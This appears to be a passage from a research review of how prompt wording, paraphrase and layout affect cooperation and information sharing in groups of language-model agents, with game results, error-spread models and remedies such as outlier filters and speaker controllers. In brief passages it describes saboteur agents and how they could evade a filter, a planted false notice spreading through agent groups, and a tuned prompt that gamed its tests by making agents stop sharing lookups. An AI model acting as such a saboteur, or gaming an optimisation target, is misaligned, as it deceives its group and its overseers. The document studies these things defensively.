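A different instruction fixed the problem by telling agents to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, such as a code that could just as well be reversed. With it, every pairing of four recent models earned exactly 5 points in all of its games. However, the same instruction hurt performance in a ten-round version, where players can establish a code in the early rounds and use it afterwards. GPT-5.2's average fell from 82.7 points to 50.0 because its agents kept spending points on the safe option.

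### How general the effect of a copy is

Telling models that their partner is a copy does not do harm in every game. Ballestero and colleagues also told models that their partner was an identical copy. The models then wrote much more about the partner's identity, but the rate at which they matched or differed hardly changed. Naming a city is easier than signalling with a light, because famous cities give both players an obvious answer, while nothing about a lit bulb suggests cats rather than dogs.

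In an older experiment, the effect depended on the rest of the prompt. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and a large Qwen3) play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before the players split it equally. Each model read either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself.

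Telling a model that it was playing against itself raised contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points when both players were prompted to maximise their own points, but lowered them by 0.4 to 2.8 points when both were prompted to prioritise the common good. Models that expect opponents to be selfish may trust a copy more than a stranger, but that wouldn't explain why cooperative models trust a copy less.

Long and Teplica repeated the study with rephrased prompts and describe the differences as slightly less pronounced, but their table shows a much larger change. Over all combinations of model and prompt, the average size of the effect fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and for two selfish players the effect ranged from −0.6 to +0.5. The second study also dropped the per-round reminder of the opponent's identity and no longer asked the models to explain their reasoning before choosing. Either change could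 account for the smaller effect, so the result is not strong evidence of sensitivity to wording.

### The wording of a suggested value

Software often suggests a default value that an agent can accept or change, and a shared default could help copies of an agent coordinate. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tests how the wording of such a default affects seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B.

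The study used two four-player games. In the extraction game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, which becomes worthless if the group takes too much. In the contribution game, each player gives between 0 and 30 tokens towards a target of 60, and everyone loses their tokens if the group falls short. The pull of a suggested value is the probability that the model chooses that value when the form already contains it, minus the probability when the form doesn't. For example, if a model chooses 18 with probability 0.80 when the form already contains 18 and 0.10 when it doesn't, the pull is 0.70.

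| Wording, with 18 as the example | Style | Average pull, extraction | Average pull, contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | Neutral | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value 18 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | Explicit | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of 18 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | Permission | 0.42 | 0.15 |
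| "The system suggests 18; choose your preferred number." | Instruction | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The permission style weakened the pull in both games. Compared with the neutral version, the instruction style strengthened the pull in the extraction game but slightly weakened it in the contribution game.

These sentences are much closer to being paraphrases of one another than the dining philosophers prompts are. The first three all mean that a value is filled in and the agent is free to change it, while the fourth adds a recommendation. Yet in the extraction game, Llama 3.3 chose a suggested value of 18 with a probability of 0.99 under the neutral wording and 0.00 under the permission wording. It almost never accepted a suggested value of 26 under any wording.

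Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording matters more than the choice of model. The results from the contribution game fit that claim poorly. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B showed almost no pull there under any of the four wordings, while Llama 3.3 showed a pull of 0.96 under the neutral one. The study also used only one sentence for each style, so the weak pull of the permission style could come from that sentence and not from permission in general.

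The models made single decisions with their reasoning switched off, and never played in a group. In a real contribution game, a small change in one agent's contribution could make the whole group fail. Four agents that each give a suggested 15 reach the target of 60 exactly. If a new wording leads one of them to give 14 while the others still give 15, the group misses the target and all four lose what they gave.

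## Whether wording is the cause of the failure

Suppose the outage agents blame the software release in most of their runs, and the operator concludes that the prompt was badly worded. That conclusion could mean three things, each of which predicts different results. Wording alone may have caused the failure, in which case the same instruction in other words would have worked. The failure may instead have another cause, such as a weak model, and wording may affect how often it happens. Or the wording may only have revealed a gap, either because the prompt lacks a rule about sharing or because the model is not disposed to share without being told.

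| Explanation | Faithful paraphrases | Changed instruction | Another model, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording alone produces the failure | Some bring the group close to its ceiling | Not needed | The failure may attach to different phrasings |
| Wording changes the size of a failure with another source | The rate moves, but every version leaves a gap | Helps if it addresses the other source | Both the gap and the effect of wording may change |
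| Wording reveals a missing rule or disposition | Little change | Stating the rule closes much of the gap | A model with the disposition succeeds without the rule |

Most experiments test only some of the conditions needed to isolate the effect of wording. HiddenBench's prompt comparison and the dining philosophers experiment, for example, each changed the instruction on a single model but did not test paraphrases of it. Their large gains are consistent with a rule missing from the original prompt, but phrasing may also have had an effect.

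### Tests in which prompts made little difference

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) reports the largest test of surface wording in groups. In it, 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, played six economic games in two groups of five. In one game, each agent took between 0 and 10 tokens from a common pool, and whatever remained tripled before the players shared it. The agents read either a formal prompt that stated the rules in short, separate statements or a prose version that introduced the game as a "group decision-making study".

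The outcome measure is 0 when agents do what is best for everyone and 1 when they play the selfish equilibrium. Over almost 26,000 simulated games, changing the wording moved it by 0.007, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.014. In the token game, 0.007 is less than a tenth of a token per agent. Instructing agents to reason about what the other players were thinking moved the measure 0.035 toward cooperation, which is five times as much but still small.

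The printed prompts contradict each other in places. In one game, the formal version has ten players in total, while the prose version gives the agent seven fellow participants, which makes eight in total. If the prompts the agents received contained these discrepancies, the two versions differed in more than wording and still produced nearly the same average.

However, opposite reactions in different models would cancel out in an average over 41 models. The result therefore shows that neither version is generally better, but a particular model could still be sensitive to the choice. The games also measure how much agents contribute or take, and an agent that is generous with tokens can still fail to mention a fact.

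Anthropic reported a different kind of null result in August 2026. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, with a forum for discussion and a shared code repository. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the types of team, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad.

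These prompts gave different instructions, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of phrasing. Supplying a division of labour didn't help, which suggests that the lack of one wasn't the main problem. But when every product is bad, a measure of the product can easily miss an improvement. Anthropic also averaged its two measures of collaboration over the three prompts, which hides any difference between the prompts.

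The choice of model made a visible difference in the same experiment. With 80 agents, groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the final version. Groups on newer models got most of their changes accepted. Groups on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping each agent to its own files, while agents on Sonnet 5 edited one another's files and still merged their work.

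### Stable types of behaviour, unstable rates

In *Read and Ignore* (November 2026), Kozachek and Srivastava studied agents working alone and found that rewording their instructions had some effect, but not a large one. They gave agents the files of an invented public service, such as a city's budget proposals, and very vague instructions such as "Do what you want." They then reworded two of these instructions in two ways each and ran the four new versions on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ten times in each of four scenarios.

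Each model kept its general type of behaviour under every rewording. When Llama wrote files, they contained only boilerplate. Qwen seldom wrote anything, but what it wrote agreed with the records. Output rates varied much more. Llama produced either a file or a task it had set itself in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and the scenario.

In one clean comparison, Llama produced something in 17 of 40 runs with "No task has been assigned to you" and in 32 of 40 with "There is currently no task for you to complete". The second sentence had the higher rate in all four scenarios, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. In the education scenario, Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original "Do what you want", 0% under one rewording and 100% under the other.

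Some of the other shifts may have nothing to do with wording. Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one original condition with the same prompt and the same 15 random seeds, and Llama's production rate rose from 53% to 100%. Random variation between runs would cause a difference this large less than once in a hundred repeats, so something else had probably changed, perhaps in how the provider ran the model. Llama's rates with two rewordings of that prompt had been 80% and 100% in the same scenario. The rewordings seem to have had a large effect when compared with the original 53%, but little or none when compared with the repeat.

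The stable types are also rather broad. Llama counted as a writer of boilerplate whether 10% or 60% of its runs contained boilerplate, a difference that would matter to an operator who needs an agent to report a fact every time.

### Whether a group magnifies the effect

Each agent's behaviour becomes part of what the other agents read, so a small effect of wording could grow as the agents interact. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts in the prisoner's dilemma, first with one agent playing simple programs and then with two agents playing each other. In each of ten rounds, both players choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing.

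Every agent's prompt described it as a strategic player that should maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. Ye and colleagues wrote this description as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted list than with prose. The same switch changed DeepSeek-V3.2's cooperation rate by about one point.

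The single-agent results did not predict which version of the prompt would harm cooperation between agents. Against all four programs, GPT-5.2 cooperated least with the table. Against a program that always cooperates, it earned 2 points more per round with the table than with prose, which is the difference between always defecting and always cooperating. Yet when two agents both had the table, they cooperated almost as much as with prose. Cooperation between agents broke down with the bulleted list, which had seemed less harmful than the table in the single-agent games.

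A companion study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), measured this contrast on four models. The table shows by how many percentage points the cooperation rate changed. The figures for the programs are the average size of the change across four opponents: one that copies the agent's last move, one that plays at random, one that always cooperates and one that always defects.

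| Model | Prose to bullets: against programs | Prose to bullets: two agents | Prose to table: against programs | Prose to table: two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction magnified the effect of bullets in three models and almost erased the effect of the table in GPT-5.2. The study's 12 such comparisons per model also cover the description of the game and the layout of the history. Of the 48 results, 9 show a larger effect between two agents, 15 a smaller one and 24 no detectable difference. Ten of the 15 reductions come from Claude Haiku 4.5. The intervals behind these counts are not adjusted for multiple comparisons, so two or three of the 24 detected differences could be due to chance. Even so, the results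 don't support a general rule that groups amplify the effects of wording.

The rules of the game explain how both outcomes can occur. If two agents answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, a prompt that makes one of them slightly more willing to defect can set off a long run of retaliation. Wording matters less against an opponent that always defects, because most agents will soon defect against it under any wording. In information sharing, the effect of wording similarly depends on how the facts are distributed. If a group needs a different fact from each agent, small drops in each agent's chance of disclosure compound. But if four agents hold the same fact and one mention is enough, a rewording that lowers each agent's chance of disclosing it from 0.9 to 0.8 still leaves the group's chance above 99%.

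The reported amplification is less certain for two reasons. First, the single agent's result is an average over four programs, which dilutes an effect that appears against only one of them. If bullets changed the agent's behaviour by 75 points against the copying program and not at all against the others, the average would be 19. Second, the single agent was told that its opponent followed a fixed, unknown policy, while each paired agent was told that it faced another model with "the same prompt framing". Telling agents that their partner is similar can itself change their behaviour, so it may explain some of the difference between the two settings.

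It is also unclear whether these edits changed only the layout. The prose described an agent "focused on" its payoff, whereas the bullets were short commands, ending with one to stay strategic and competitive. The table repeated the bullets' phrases almost word for word under headings such as "Goal" and "Style". With two GPT-5.2 agents, cooperation was 98% with prose, 23% with bullets and 97% with the table, so the phrases can't explain the drop with bullets. Gemini behaved almost identically with bullets and the table but differently with prose, as expected if it was responding to the phrases. The edits may therefore have affected GPT-5.2 through layout and Gemini through wording.

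The companion study also simulated a social network of 100 agents over 15 rounds. Rewriting the agents' profiles from bullets to prose changed the share of replies and reposts that they directed to agents with other opinions. This share rose by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 agents and fell by 7 points for DeepSeek-V4-flash agents. Opposite effects like these would cancel in an average over many models. They matter for information sharing because an agent's choice of whom to answer affects which agents facts reach.

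### How an error spreads

Wording can also matter by starting an error that then spreads by itself. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled the spread of one false claim through a group. Let $s_j(t)$ be the probability that agent $j$ relies on the claim in round $t$, and let $\beta$ be the chance that one agent's use of it leads a reader to adopt it too. If the messages act independently, the chance that agent $i$ adopts the claim from the agents it reads is

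$$1 - \prod_{j}\bigl(1 - \beta s_j(t)\bigr).$$

With $\beta = 0.37$, hearing the claim from one agent gives a 37% chance of adoption, and hearing it from four gives 84% ($1 - 0.63^4$). Agents may also drop the claim, with probability $\delta$ per round. While few agents hold it, the claim spreads if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta,$$

where the matrix $A$ records who reads whom and $\rho(A)$, its spectral radius, measures how strongly the connections reinforce a signal that circulates through the group. In a group of five where everyone reads everyone else, $\rho(A) = 4$. The condition concerns groups whose messages can circulate. In a strictly one-way chain $\rho(A)$ is zero, yet an error can still pass from each agent to the next until it reaches the end.

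Near the threshold, a small change in wording could have a large effect. In the group of five, with $\delta = 0.4$, the claim shrinks by 8% per round at $\beta = 0.08$ and grows by 8% at $\beta = 0.12$. But the values Xie and colleagues fitted to real runs are far from the threshold. In groups where all agents exchanged messages, $\beta$ was 0.37 and $\delta$ was 0.025. Even with $\rho(A)$ as low as 1, a rewording would have to make agents about fifteen times less receptive to stop the spread. An instruction that led agents to check claims, and so raised $\delta$, might have a larger effect.

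Xie and colleagues then planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions in six frameworks (software packages for building agent groups). In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in set-ups with a reviewer. The spread also depended on which agent was affected first. In LangGraph, where a supervisor directs the other agents, an error planted in the supervisor reached the whole group, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% of it.

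They conclude that the spread results from structure and is "not a quirk of a particular prompt". The contrast between supervisor and worker supports the idea that structure matters, but wording could matter too, since this test did not compare several phrasings of the agents' prompts. The notice also arrived as part of an agent's instructions, which agents normally follow, so the test is better evidence of how a group passes on an error than of how readily the first agent makes one.

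### Errors that coincide

The formula treats each agent's influence as independent, which is doubtful when all agents run on one model and read the same prompt. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, the agents all started at the same time, and 18 of 30 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They made the same choice from the same starting point, without copying a mistake from one another.

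A majority vote doesn't protect against errors that agents make together. Suppose an ambiguous phrase gives each of five agents a 20% chance of misreading the task. The majority is wrong in about 6% of runs if the agents misread it independently, but in 20% if they always misread it together. In the second case, the group is no more reliable than a single agent, even though its unanimity looks like confirmation.

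A shared prompt is only one source of this uniformity. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction without suggesting a subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The prompt did not suggest the title, so the habit must come mostly from the model. Wording each agent's prompt differently might therefore stop agents from sharing some errors but not others.

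Because agents in the same group behave alike, experimenters should count a run with five agents as one test of a prompt rather than five independent tests.

### Separating wording from chance

Suppose an experimenter runs five paraphrases of the outage prompts 40 times each, and the groups find the expired certificate in 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 70% of runs. The best and worst paraphrases are 30 percentage points apart, which looks like a strong effect of wording.

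The average rate is 0.55, and the variance between the five rates is

$$\frac{(-0.15)^2 + (-0.05)^2 + 0^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.15^2}{4} = 0.0125.$$

Some of this would appear even if the experimenter had used the same prompt five times. With a true success rate of 0.55 and 40 runs, the sampling variance is

$$\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{40} \approx 0.006.$$

Chance alone would therefore produce about half of the observed variance. Subtracting it leaves roughly 0.006 for wording, or a standard deviation of about 8 points. Five identical prompts would differ by 18 points between best and worst on average, so the observed gap of 30 points is weaker evidence for an effect of wording than it seems. Under a chi-squared test, differences this large would occur about 9% of the time if wording had no effect.

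More runs would show whether the differences between the five rates are due to chance. If the same rates came from 160 runs each, the expected sampling variance would be only 0.0015, and chance would produce differences this large about twice in a million experiments.

Since about half of the variance is noise, the best estimate for the version that scored 70% is about halfway between that score and the average, at roughly 63%. An operator who adopts this version should expect it to score below 70%. If a single agent with all the facts scores 95%, the best of the five wordings is 25 points short even without this adjustment.

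The subtraction assumes that the runs are independent and that nothing else changed between versions. The repeat of Llama's original prompt in *Read and Ignore* shows that the second assumption can fail. If the experimenter tests one wording in March and another in June, any change to the service running the model will look like an effect of wording. Unsound scoring rules could also create a false effect of wording, as they once did in tests of single models, which looked far more sensitive to wording than they were.

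### Faulty specifications and faulty interaction

Another approach is to read the records of failed runs and sort the failures by type. Cemri, Pan and colleagues did this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which introduced a taxonomy called MAST. It has 14 types of failure in three categories:

- Specification and system design: agents disobey the task or their role, repeat steps, lose the conversation history, or don't know when to stop.
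- Misalignment between agents: they restart a conversation, fail to ask for clarification, drift from the task, withhold information, ignore another agent's input, or act against their own reasoning.
- Verification: they stop too early, or check the result badly or not at all.

The specification category was the largest, with a little over two-fifths of the failures, and misalignment between agents accounted for about a third. The first figure is not the share caused by wording. An agent may disobey its role because the prompt describes the role poorly or because the model follows instructions poorly, and the record of the run looks the same either way. Lost history, which also counts under specification, is often a software fault. Wording may also contribute to failures in the misalignment category. For example, an agent that fails to ask for clarification is counted there, although one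 more sentence in its prompt might have prevented the failure.

Withheld information was among the rarest types of failure. This seems to conflict with the hidden-profile experiments, but the tasks differ, and omissions are hard to spot in a transcript because the reader has to know what information the agent had.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two systems. In ChatDev, where agents play the staff of a software company, clearer role prompts raised success on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. Changing the structure, so that work continued until a senior agent approved it, raised success to 40.6%. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so chance could account for the differences. In the second system, which solved mathematics problems, a better-organised prompt with an added verification section raised accuracy from roughly 84% to 89%. Both prompt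 changes helped, but about two-thirds of the programming tasks still failed with the clearer role prompts.

### How far each explanation holds

Wording alone can determine the outcome for a particular model and prompt. Two GPT-5.2 agents went from cooperating almost constantly to defecting often when the description of their character was rewritten as a list. The closest case for information sharing is the shared-store experiment, in which pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded much less often with the second set of prompts, but those prompts differed from the first set in more than wording.

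Wording does not explain the failure in general, because the same edit affects different models very differently. If a phrase were bad in itself, changing it should help most models, and the average across 41 models should have moved by more than 0.007.

A missing rule explains the largest gains from changes to the prompt, such as the end of deadlocks among the dining philosophers. It doesn't explain Mythos 5's lead on Anthropic's hidden profiles, which came from the model. The experiments tested each successful rule in only one wording, so they don't show whether it would work in others.

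The explanations may also be connected. When an instruction leaves the agent to judge what is relevant, a paraphrase can change that judgement. Wording would then matter most where the instruction leaves a choice open, and sensitivity to paraphrase would be a symptom of a missing rule. The wide swings under "Do what you want" fit this idea, since that instruction leaves more open than most. If the idea is right, stating the rule in the prompt should shrink the differences between paraphrases, even with the same model.

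## Building and testing groups that depend less on wording

A team that suspects its prompts lack a rule still has to find the rule and word it well. It can search for better prompts automatically or have a coordinating model write them. It can also move some rules into software that controls what the agents read and which one speaks next. In every case the agents still read some text, so the team also needs to test how much the wording matters.

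### Searching for better prompts

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, automated the search with a method called MASS. It uses an existing prompt optimiser, MIPRO, in which a model proposes up to ten instructions for each agent. MIPRO combines them with up to three worked examples, taken from the model's own correct answers, and keeps the combination that scores best on a set of validation questions. MASS applies it in three stages:

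1. It tunes the prompt of a single agent, then the prompts of small building blocks made from that agent, such as two agents whose answers a third one debates.
2. With those prompts fixed, it tries different connections, such as more agents answering in parallel or more rounds of debate.
3. It tunes all the prompts again, together, in the best arrangement. Until then, MASS has tuned each prompt only for a single agent or a small block, and not for the full group.

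The second stage favours blocks that did well in the first. Each block's influence is its score divided by the single agent's score. Suppose the single agent scores 0.60, debate 0.63 and mutual checking 0.57, which gives influences of 1.05 and 0.95. If these are the only two options, MASS gives debate the selection probability

$$\frac{e^{1.05/0.05}}{e^{1.05/0.05}+e^{0.95/0.05}} \approx 0.88.$$

On eight benchmarks of mathematics, reading and programming, a single agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, averaged 65.3%. A debate with untuned prompts averaged 70.3%, and the groups that MASS found averaged 78.8%. The best tuned building block scored about 6 points more than a tuned single agent. Searching over connections added about 3 points, and the final round of tuning added about 2. The gain from the final round is the best measure of how much prompts contributed to the group's work,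 because the prompts changed while the connections stayed the same. However, MIPRO changes instructions and adds examples, so these 2 points don't measure the effect of paraphrasing. The benchmarks also don't divide the facts among the agents.

MASS is now mainly of historical interest. *MASPO* (2026) tunes a group's prompts jointly and uses the search technique from MASS as a baseline. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) varies the task, connections, team size and communication rules to find out when tuning helps.

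A tuned prompt may do worse under conditions that differ from those of the search. Part of its score can be luck, because the search tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores highest. Zhou and colleagues allowed for this by reporting results on questions the search had not used.

The prompt may also suit only one model. AFlow, a rival method, uses a model to design the group. Zhou and colleagues found that its designer prompt worked properly only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they had to keep Claude as the designer even though Gemini did the tasks. Finally, a prompt search can exploit a pattern in its test tasks. This happened when a tuned prompt led Muse Spark 1.1 agents to stop looking up information for each other.

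### Prompts written by a coordinating model

In many systems, one model divides the work and writes the prompts for the other agents, so a fact can be lost before the agents exchange any messages. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models tell each agent what it needs and nothing else.

Each of the 110 scenarios has 2 to 6 roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. In one scenario, five agents solve mathematical problems. They are a dispatcher, a theorist, a coder, a reviewer for the theory and a reviewer for the code. One piece of information is an instruction to report difficulties at the end of every turn. It belongs in every agent's prompt except the dispatcher's, because the dispatcher only receives the reports. Another piece explains how to judge the theory, so it belongs in the theory reviewer's prompt and not the theorist's. Every scenario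 also contains a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, that is useful to the model writing the prompts but to none of the agents.

The model does each scenario in two ways, by assigning the numbered pieces to roles and by writing the prompts out in full. It passes only if every role gets all the pieces it needs and no others. To score a written prompt, software looks for the words and short phrases that distinguish each piece from the rest. A required piece counts as included if at least 70% of its distinctive text appears, and an unneeded one counts as left out if less than 30% does. The software agreed with human annotators in 712 of 716 cases.

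Across 33 models, the average pass rate was 17.2%. The table gives results for eight of them.

| Model | Passed when assigning pieces | Passed when writing prompts | Combined | Required pieces found in written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 62.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.6% | 41.8% | 42.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.4% | 45.0% | 35.7% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 32.0% | 95.4% |
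| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.0% | 16.4% | 25.7% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 23.6% | 21.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 94.2% |

The pass rates probably understate how good the prompts were. A model that gets each placement right 95% of the time will pass a scenario with 20 placements only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). Claude Opus 4.8 included 94.2% of the required pieces but often added things the agents didn't need, including the distractor. Extra material can do harm. For example, a coder who receives the private tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem. But for a group that has to pool its facts, a missing piece is usually worse than an extra one, and the pass rate penalises both equally.

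Gemini 3.1 Pro left out more than a third of the required pieces in both versions of the task. Claude Sonnet 5 included 94.4% when it assigned numbers but only 57.6% when it wrote prompts. It may have dropped facts while writing, or reworded them so freely that the software no longer detected them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the scoring. If Sonnet 5 did drop facts, software that pasted the chosen pieces into each prompt word for word would prevent most of the loss.

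Shared background was easy to omit because it belonged to several roles. Across 27 of the models, reviewers failed to get it in 17% to 45% of cases, depending on how roles were arranged. More thought before writing didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% of a 30-scenario subset at medium reasoning effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort. Telling three small models to list each agent's needs first did not raise their pass rates.

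Sun and colleagues never ran the agents on these prompts, so their results don't show how often a bad prompt would make the group fail.

### Discarding extreme proposals

Software around the agents can enforce a rule no matter how the agents interpret their prompts. One such rule is the scripted disclosure that raised GPT-4.1 groups above 90% on hidden profiles. Anand and Pappas used another in the game where agents must agree on a number. Before an agent sees the latest proposals, the software sorts them and removes the $f$ lowest and the $f$ highest.

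Suppose five honest agents propose 20, 22, 23, 23 and 25, and two saboteurs propose 48 and 49. The average is 30, which is higher than any honest proposal. With $f = 2$, the software removes 20, 22, 48 and 49. The agents see only 23, 23 and 25, which average 23.7.

If there are at most $f$ saboteurs, every remaining number lies within the range of the honest proposals. Any remaining number and the $f$ numbers removed from the top make $f+1$ numbers, so at least one of them came from an honest agent. Some honest proposal is therefore at least as high as the remaining number. By the same argument for the numbers removed from the bottom, some honest proposal is at least as low.

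At a temperature of 0.5, groups with two saboteurs agreed in 1 of 10 runs without the filter and in all 10 with it. With four saboteurs, the figures were 3 and 10. The filter also seemed to help when there were no saboteurs and the software was set to expect six saboteurs. Agreement rose from 6 runs to 10, though with so few runs this gain could be luck. That setting leaves only the middle two or three of 15 proposals, so all the agents read nearly the same numbers.

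The saboteurs' prompts instructed them to push towards the ends of the range, and the filter removes extreme proposals. Saboteurs who proposed numbers among the honest ones could get past it. The filter also doesn't choose the agents' numbers, and the honest agents still depend on a sentence in their prompt instructing them to move towards "the bulk of the other proposals".

Filtering out outliers suits decisions where the agents can settle on any shared number. In a hidden profile, though, the report that should change the group's decision may come from a single agent, and the filter could remove it.

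### Choosing who speaks next

Consilience, the communication controller that Babu and colleagues built for hidden profiles, encourages such reports. Before each turn, every agent states a probability for each possible answer. The software then requests a particular kind of message from a particular agent. In the simplest version, fixed rules make the choice:

- If the group is confident but recent messages added little evidence, the agent whose probabilities differ most from the average has to test the leading answer.
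- If the agents disagree strongly, the same agent has to explain the evidence for its view.
- If the discussion has become repetitive, the agent that has spoken least has to state one new fact.
- In other cases, the agent that has spoken least gives brief evidence for or against an option.

The group can vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if one answer has strong support, disagreement is low and the consensus is not premature. The warning score for premature consensus depends on the leading answer's average probability $p^*$ and a score $G$, from 0 to 1, for the new evidence in the latest message. If $p^*$ is above 0.70 and $G$ is below 0.30 in an early round, the warning score is $p^*(1-G)$; otherwise it is zero. If the outage agents gave the software release an average probability of 0.8 in round three, after a message with $G = 0.1$, the warning score would be 0.72, and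 the controller would ask for a challenge instead of a vote.

With these rules, the groups solved an average of 83% of the HiddenBench tasks across 12 open-weight models, compared with 26% for discussions in a fixed order. The controller may not account for all of that gain. Babu and colleagues took the 26% from the benchmark instead of rerunning the discussions with their own prompts, which label each agent's private facts as "visible only to you" and instruct it to share relevant evidence. HiddenBench's default prompt does neither, and similar additions helped GPT-4.1 without any controller. Running a fixed-order discussion with the Consilience prompts would show how much the controller adds. When Babu and colleagues removed one kind of request at a time from the rule-based version, accuracy never fell by more than 4.6 points.

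The full system also requires many model calls because it tries every option from the same point in the discussion and compares the results before committing to a request. With four agents and four kinds of request, one turn takes at least 20 calls, four for messages and sixteen for sets of probabilities. Without the trials it would take five. The trials provide a statistical guarantee that the controller's proposed request will rarely score much worse than the best one available. That score is the software's own rating of the discussion, so the guarantee does not cover the final answer. On the same 12 models, the rule-based version averaged 82% without the trials and 83% with them, so most teams could probably leave them out.

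Stopping early saves calls but lowers accuracy. In a test on Qwen3-8B, with requests chosen at random from the acceptable ones, two versions of the controller stopped after three to five rounds on average and succeeded in 63% to 65% of trials. The two that continued for nearly ten rounds succeeded in 83%.

### Questions and numbers at handoffs

A smaller intervention is to check each message passed between agents. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 records of agent groups and sorted the errors at handoffs into four types. In 36.8% of cases a message contained a wrong or damaged result, and in 29.1% it lacked a necessary detail. In 27.3% the two agents used the same name or symbol for different things, and in 6.8% the task went to an agent unsuited to it.

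The AgentAsk system adds a small model that reads every handoff and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say. If the database-log agent in the outage example wrote "application errors confirmed on several servers", a good question would be whether those servers had the new release. The small model first learned from a stronger model's questions. Further training rewarded it for correct final answers and penalised repeated questions, because every question takes time.

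Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing systems whose agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Average accuracy on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points. In the three systems with detailed cost figures, runs took 3% to 19% longer and cost 3% to 10% more. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, accuracy rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points, but runs took 21% to 40% longer and cost 18% to 44% more.

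By AgentAsk's assessment, one question was enough for 82.5% of the missing details but only 58.3% of the confused references. The answers may still have been wrong. These benchmarks also don't test hidden profiles, and a model that reads only the handoff may not detect that the sender has another relevant fact.

Agents can also exchange numbers instead of prose. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents half the map of a small maze. The agents took turns sending their probabilities for the next move. Sending raw probabilities was often no more useful than naming a move, because the probabilities didn't match how often the models were right. So Shi and colleagues trained a small correction on 100 mazes. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90%, for instance, the correction would lower the 90% to about 60%.

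After four rounds, the correction at least doubled the share of mazes solved on all four models tested, which included GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal odds of down and right worked about as well, because down or right was correct 97% of the time in these mazes. Exchanging full written replies worked much worse, and the two models that Shi and colleagues tested this way solved almost no mazes. Agents that exchange only probabilities avoid some misunderstandings, but they can't share the facts behind those probabilities.

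### A test plan for wording

None of these studies measured whether its remedy makes a group less sensitive to paraphrase. A team can test that on its own system:

1. Fix the model version, the temperature, the tasks, the message order and the scoring. Measure the full-information score.
2. Write about ten paraphrases of the agents' system prompts, including every sentence about sharing, and a few versions that change only the layout.
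3. Give each version to two people who have not seen the original. Ask them which facts the agent must share, with whom and when, how long its messages may be, and what it should do if it isn't sure a fact is relevant. Discard any version that leads to different answers from the original.
4. Add the original prompt a second time under another label, to show how much results vary by chance. Also add a changed instruction, such as "report all findings", to check that the test can detect a real effect.
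5. Run all the versions on the same tasks, in random order and over the same days, so that a change in the provider's service does not look like an effect of wording.
6. Record for each necessary fact whether its holder disclosed it, whether later agents passed it on and whether the group used it.
7. Report the mean, the worst wording and the full-information score, with a margin of error for each.

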